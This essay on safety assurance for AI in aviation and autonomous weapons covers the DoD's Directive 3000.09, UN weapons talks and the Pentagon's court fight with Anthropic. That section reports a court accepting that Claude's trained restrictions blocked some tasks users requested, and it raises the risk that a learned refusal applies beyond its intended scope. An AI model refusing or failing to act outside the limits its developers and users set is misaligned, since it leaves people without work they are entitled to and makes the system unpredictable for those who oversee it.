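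The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a process called learning assurance. Its 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist people and systems that work together with them. Under the proposal, developers define the conditions in which a neural network will operate and show that the training data cover them. They also show that the network works on data it was not trained on, and that the software on the aircraft behaves like the trained network. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on formal guidance for AI in aviation.

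The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 roadmap separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from systems that continue to learn in use. The FAA plans to start with low-risk uses and build on existing safety requirements. Its roadmap gives principles rather than the specific objectives that EASA's paper gives manufacturers. But a detailed list of objectives can give false confidence if engineers do not yet know how to meet some of them. For example, showing that training data cover everything an aircraft will encounter is as hard as completing a list of hazards.

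Formal methods could provide some of the evidence EASA wants. A proof that covers every input within given limits, like those for the ACAS Xu networks, is stronger evidence than a test on a sample of inputs. Another option is to add a checker with a simple recovery manoeuvre, because engineers can apply the established methods to the checker. ASTM International's standard F3269 covers this arrangement in aircraft.

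### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American autonomous weapons go through an approval process that American cars do not, set out in the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive requires "rigorous" verification of hardware and software, and realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. Such tests might include decoys and jamming. Verification here means checking by any suitable method, so a proof could count as evidence but is not required.

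It does require something like a safety envelope. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. Part of this is easy to write as a rule:

**G** ( attacking → in_area ∧ in_time ).

Engineers could prove that a checker enforces this rule, assuming that the weapon's position estimate is accurate. An enemy could make that estimate wrong by falsifying the satellite navigation signal, which is one reason for testing against an adversary.

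The directive also requires designers to make sure that a weapon's commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use of force. It doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't require a person to approve each target. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to activate the weapon. Asaro would probably not accept this as sufficient, because nobody considers the particular person who is killed.

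Senior officials have to approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Among other things, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that lawyers have reviewed it and that operators can understand its displays. They also check for a system to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use, which could reveal that a list of protected sites had gone out of date.

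A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or expected enemy countermeasures requires a new review. After initial operational testing, engineers must check that later software changes have not weakened critical safety features. If a change affects how the weapon switches between operating states, the whole system may need retesting. Model checking is well suited to examining these transitions.

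Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, though not from the testing. They include operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by engaging objects such as missiles and aircraft. Patriot and Aegis appear to fit that description in their automatic modes. The review would not delay their response to incoming missiles, because it takes place years before any attack. Defensive systems can also kill friendly crews, as Patriot did in 2003.

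The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so a program that proposes targets to an officer seems to be outside it unless the program is part of a weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

In the directive, the meaning of safety depends on the mission. Minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and explicitly does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging a target. This is reasonable for a weapon, but somebody has to decide what level is acceptable, because the directive sets no number.

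### Guidelines in practice

The GAO reported in October 2026 on how closely military AI projects followed a related set of guidelines from 2021. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of ten officials, each working on a different project. Some projects identify targets automatically. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines, but four officials said their project's requirements did not align with them. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment.

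These figures cover only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. They are also based on officials' answers rather than an inspection of test results. The office responsible for education on the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, which is more telling because a requirement to collect evidence does little without staff who know how to judge it.

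### The rewrite that the White House ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. The memorandum also called for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for adapting commercial or open-source AI. A week after the signing, Senator Gallego's office (2026) published a letter objecting to the deadline. As of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version of the directive, so the 2023 text remains the latest public one.

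Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, warned that weaker safeguards could lead to the deaths of American troops, allies and civilians. He also argued that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in a country that hosts American forces, hoping that the host government would then close its bases or airspace to them. A weapon that works well in ordinary tests could still fail this way, so the argument supports keeping the tests against adversaries.

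Gallego asked six questions, including how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or by software that recommends targets. He also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to reducing harm to civilians. He requested answers by 26 June.

There is a case for changing the directive. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and that the definitions should be updated but not entirely replaced. A quicker review would also be justified where officials repeat others' work. Neither change would require less testing.

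The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons. An existing law requires it to notify Congress of changes, but Congress does not have to approve them. A bill that Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March 2026 would restrict the use of autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation. If the bill became law, the Pentagon could not change those restrictions on its own.

The military also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. Doctrine guides how staffs select and approve targets, so it matters for the decision-support software that the directive doesn't cover. Joint doctrine has traditionally separated two checks: whether the intelligence about a target is accurate, and whether attacking it would comply with the law and the rules of engagement. Software could speed up both, but an officer who relied on the same program for both would no longer have two independent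 checks.

### Faster reviews and evidence from combat

The Pentagon has tried to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September requiring officials who review these systems to treat delay as an operational risk. A task force will keep a shared collection of hazard assessments and approved safety measures. For systems that have already passed tests, permission to connect to military networks should take days or weeks instead of months.

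As Vincent describes it, the memo sets no deadline for the weapon safety reviews themselves. Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026) reported on 10 November that Hegseth had issued a corrected version.

Delay carries a risk because a base without a counter-drone weapon is exposed to attack. A fair comparison would also count the risk that the weapon mistakes a friendly aircraft for a drone. Sharing hazard assessments could save time without weakening safety, provided reviewers check that the earlier assessment fits the new site, since an assessment from an empty desert range would be a poor guide to a base beside a civilian airport.

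Hegseth also plans a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Project Agincourt, the initiative setting it up, has until October 2027 to do so. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo that sets earlier deadlines. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a letter from the project's leaders on what will count as evidence: "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale."

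This argument from operating records has some of the same strengths as Waymo's crash data, since combat includes conditions that nobody thought to test. Combat records can quickly show whether a drone reaches its target, but they are much worse at revealing rare mistakes. If a weapon correctly ignores 500 friendly flights in an exercise, its error rate is below about 0.6% per flight, with 95% confidence. At 0.6%, it would still make about 250 errors over the 41,000 coalition sorties of the 2003 Iraq campaign.

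Waymo's record is also useful because companies have to report crashes. Nobody reliably reports every civilian whom a weapon mistakes for a combatant, since these deaths may be recorded as successful strikes. Combat performance can therefore look better than it is unless somebody investigates on the ground.

### Anthropic's restrictions

Suppliers may also have views on what evidence is sufficient. The AI company Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon but refused to let its Claude models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March 2026. The Pentagon then ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them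 in defence work.

Anthropic challenged two designations in separate courts, under different laws, and got opposite results. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside one designation because the law behind it concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that the California court also granted a permanent injunction. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and the majority held that this does not require bad intent.

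MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority accepted the Pentagon's concern that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" when needed. It did so because Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude that had stopped the model from doing some tasks government users requested. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

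The court did not decide whether a weapon controlled by Claude would be safe. The Pentagon's worry about predictability is still fair, because a restriction that a model has learned may apply in situations its developers did not intend. A written filter outside the model would be easier to inspect, but it might not have changed the ruling. The majority looked at what a supplier does to a product's function, so a filter that the customer could not switch off might count as manipulation too.

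On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. No decision appears to have been published by early December, so the designation still stands.

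### The weapons convention

International rules could set a common minimum for evidence. States that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. According to a United Nations transcript, their group of governmental experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report contains a set of elements for a possible agreement.

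Much of the debate concerned human control and predictability. The experts' draft from the previous December, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The draft's standard is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", whereas the American directive refers only to judgement. A commander who launches a weapon that cannot be called back has exercised judgement but has little control afterwards.

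At the experts' final session, one delegation accepted the words "predictable" and "explainable" but wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" before them. According to the United Nations transcript, it argued that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep the weapon's effects within the law. It also wanted simulations to be "realistic". The qualifier makes sense because no weapon is perfectly predictable, but it lets each state decide what counts as adequate. One state might require a proof that the weapon stays inside its authorised area, while another might accept a few dozen successful tests.

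States could also attach their own understanding to the agreed words. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey did this before the adoption, when it said it was ready to join the consensus on a "clear understanding" about the set of elements.

News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a review conference in November gave governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

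The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that campaigners called the result a "watered-down mandate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement, though the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. She is right that a treaty remains possible, but the convention works by consensus, so the states that oppose binding rules will be able to block them again in two years.

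The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants an agreement that bans autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly and restricts all others to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. These limits would be easier to check than a requirement that weapons be "adequately predictable". Programs would also no longer have to decide whether a particular person was a civilian, which is the hardest part of distinction, though they could still mistake a school bus for a military truck.

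### Who sees the evidence and who can refuse

In the United States, the two sectors differ most in what happens after a failure.

| | Automated cars | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the evidence before use? | The company, and state officials where a permit is required | Defense Department reviewers, testers and lawyers |
| Who can refuse approval? | States such as California, but no federal agency | Senior defence officials, unless the weapon is exempt or has a waiver |
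| What must be disclosed after a failure? | Crash reports to NHTSA, and recall notices | Directive 3000.09 requires no public report |

On paper, the rules for approving weapons before use are stricter than those for automated cars. An autonomous weapon may need approval from senior officials twice, while a carmaker can approve its own safety case in a state that requires no permit. But the officials who review a weapon work for the department that wants to use it, much as Waymo's safety board is part of the company that wants to deploy the car. Under European type approval, an authority outside the company can refuse to approve the car.

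After a crash, outsiders can obtain evidence that the carmaker would prefer to keep private. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. It publishes the data, although companies can keep some details confidential. The NTSB publishes the causes it finds, and injured people can sue and demand documents. The public learned about Uber's one-second pause this way.

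Armed forces have sometimes published their inquiries, including those into the *Vincennes* and the Tornado, but they usually decide for themselves what to release. Congress has required periodic reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. Legislators can learn from these reports which weapons the Pentagon has approved, but the public may still not see the test results or learn what caused a mistaken attack.

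Some of this secrecy is justified. An enemy who knew which speeds and altitudes a Patriot battery treated as threatening could fly a missile just outside them. Carmakers have no such reason to hide the following distance their vehicles keep. For weapons, an inspector with a security clearance and no stake in the programme could examine the rules, test data and logs, then publish whether the system had met its requirements. The GAO already audits classified programmes, but it can only recommend changes and cannot stop a weapon from entering service.
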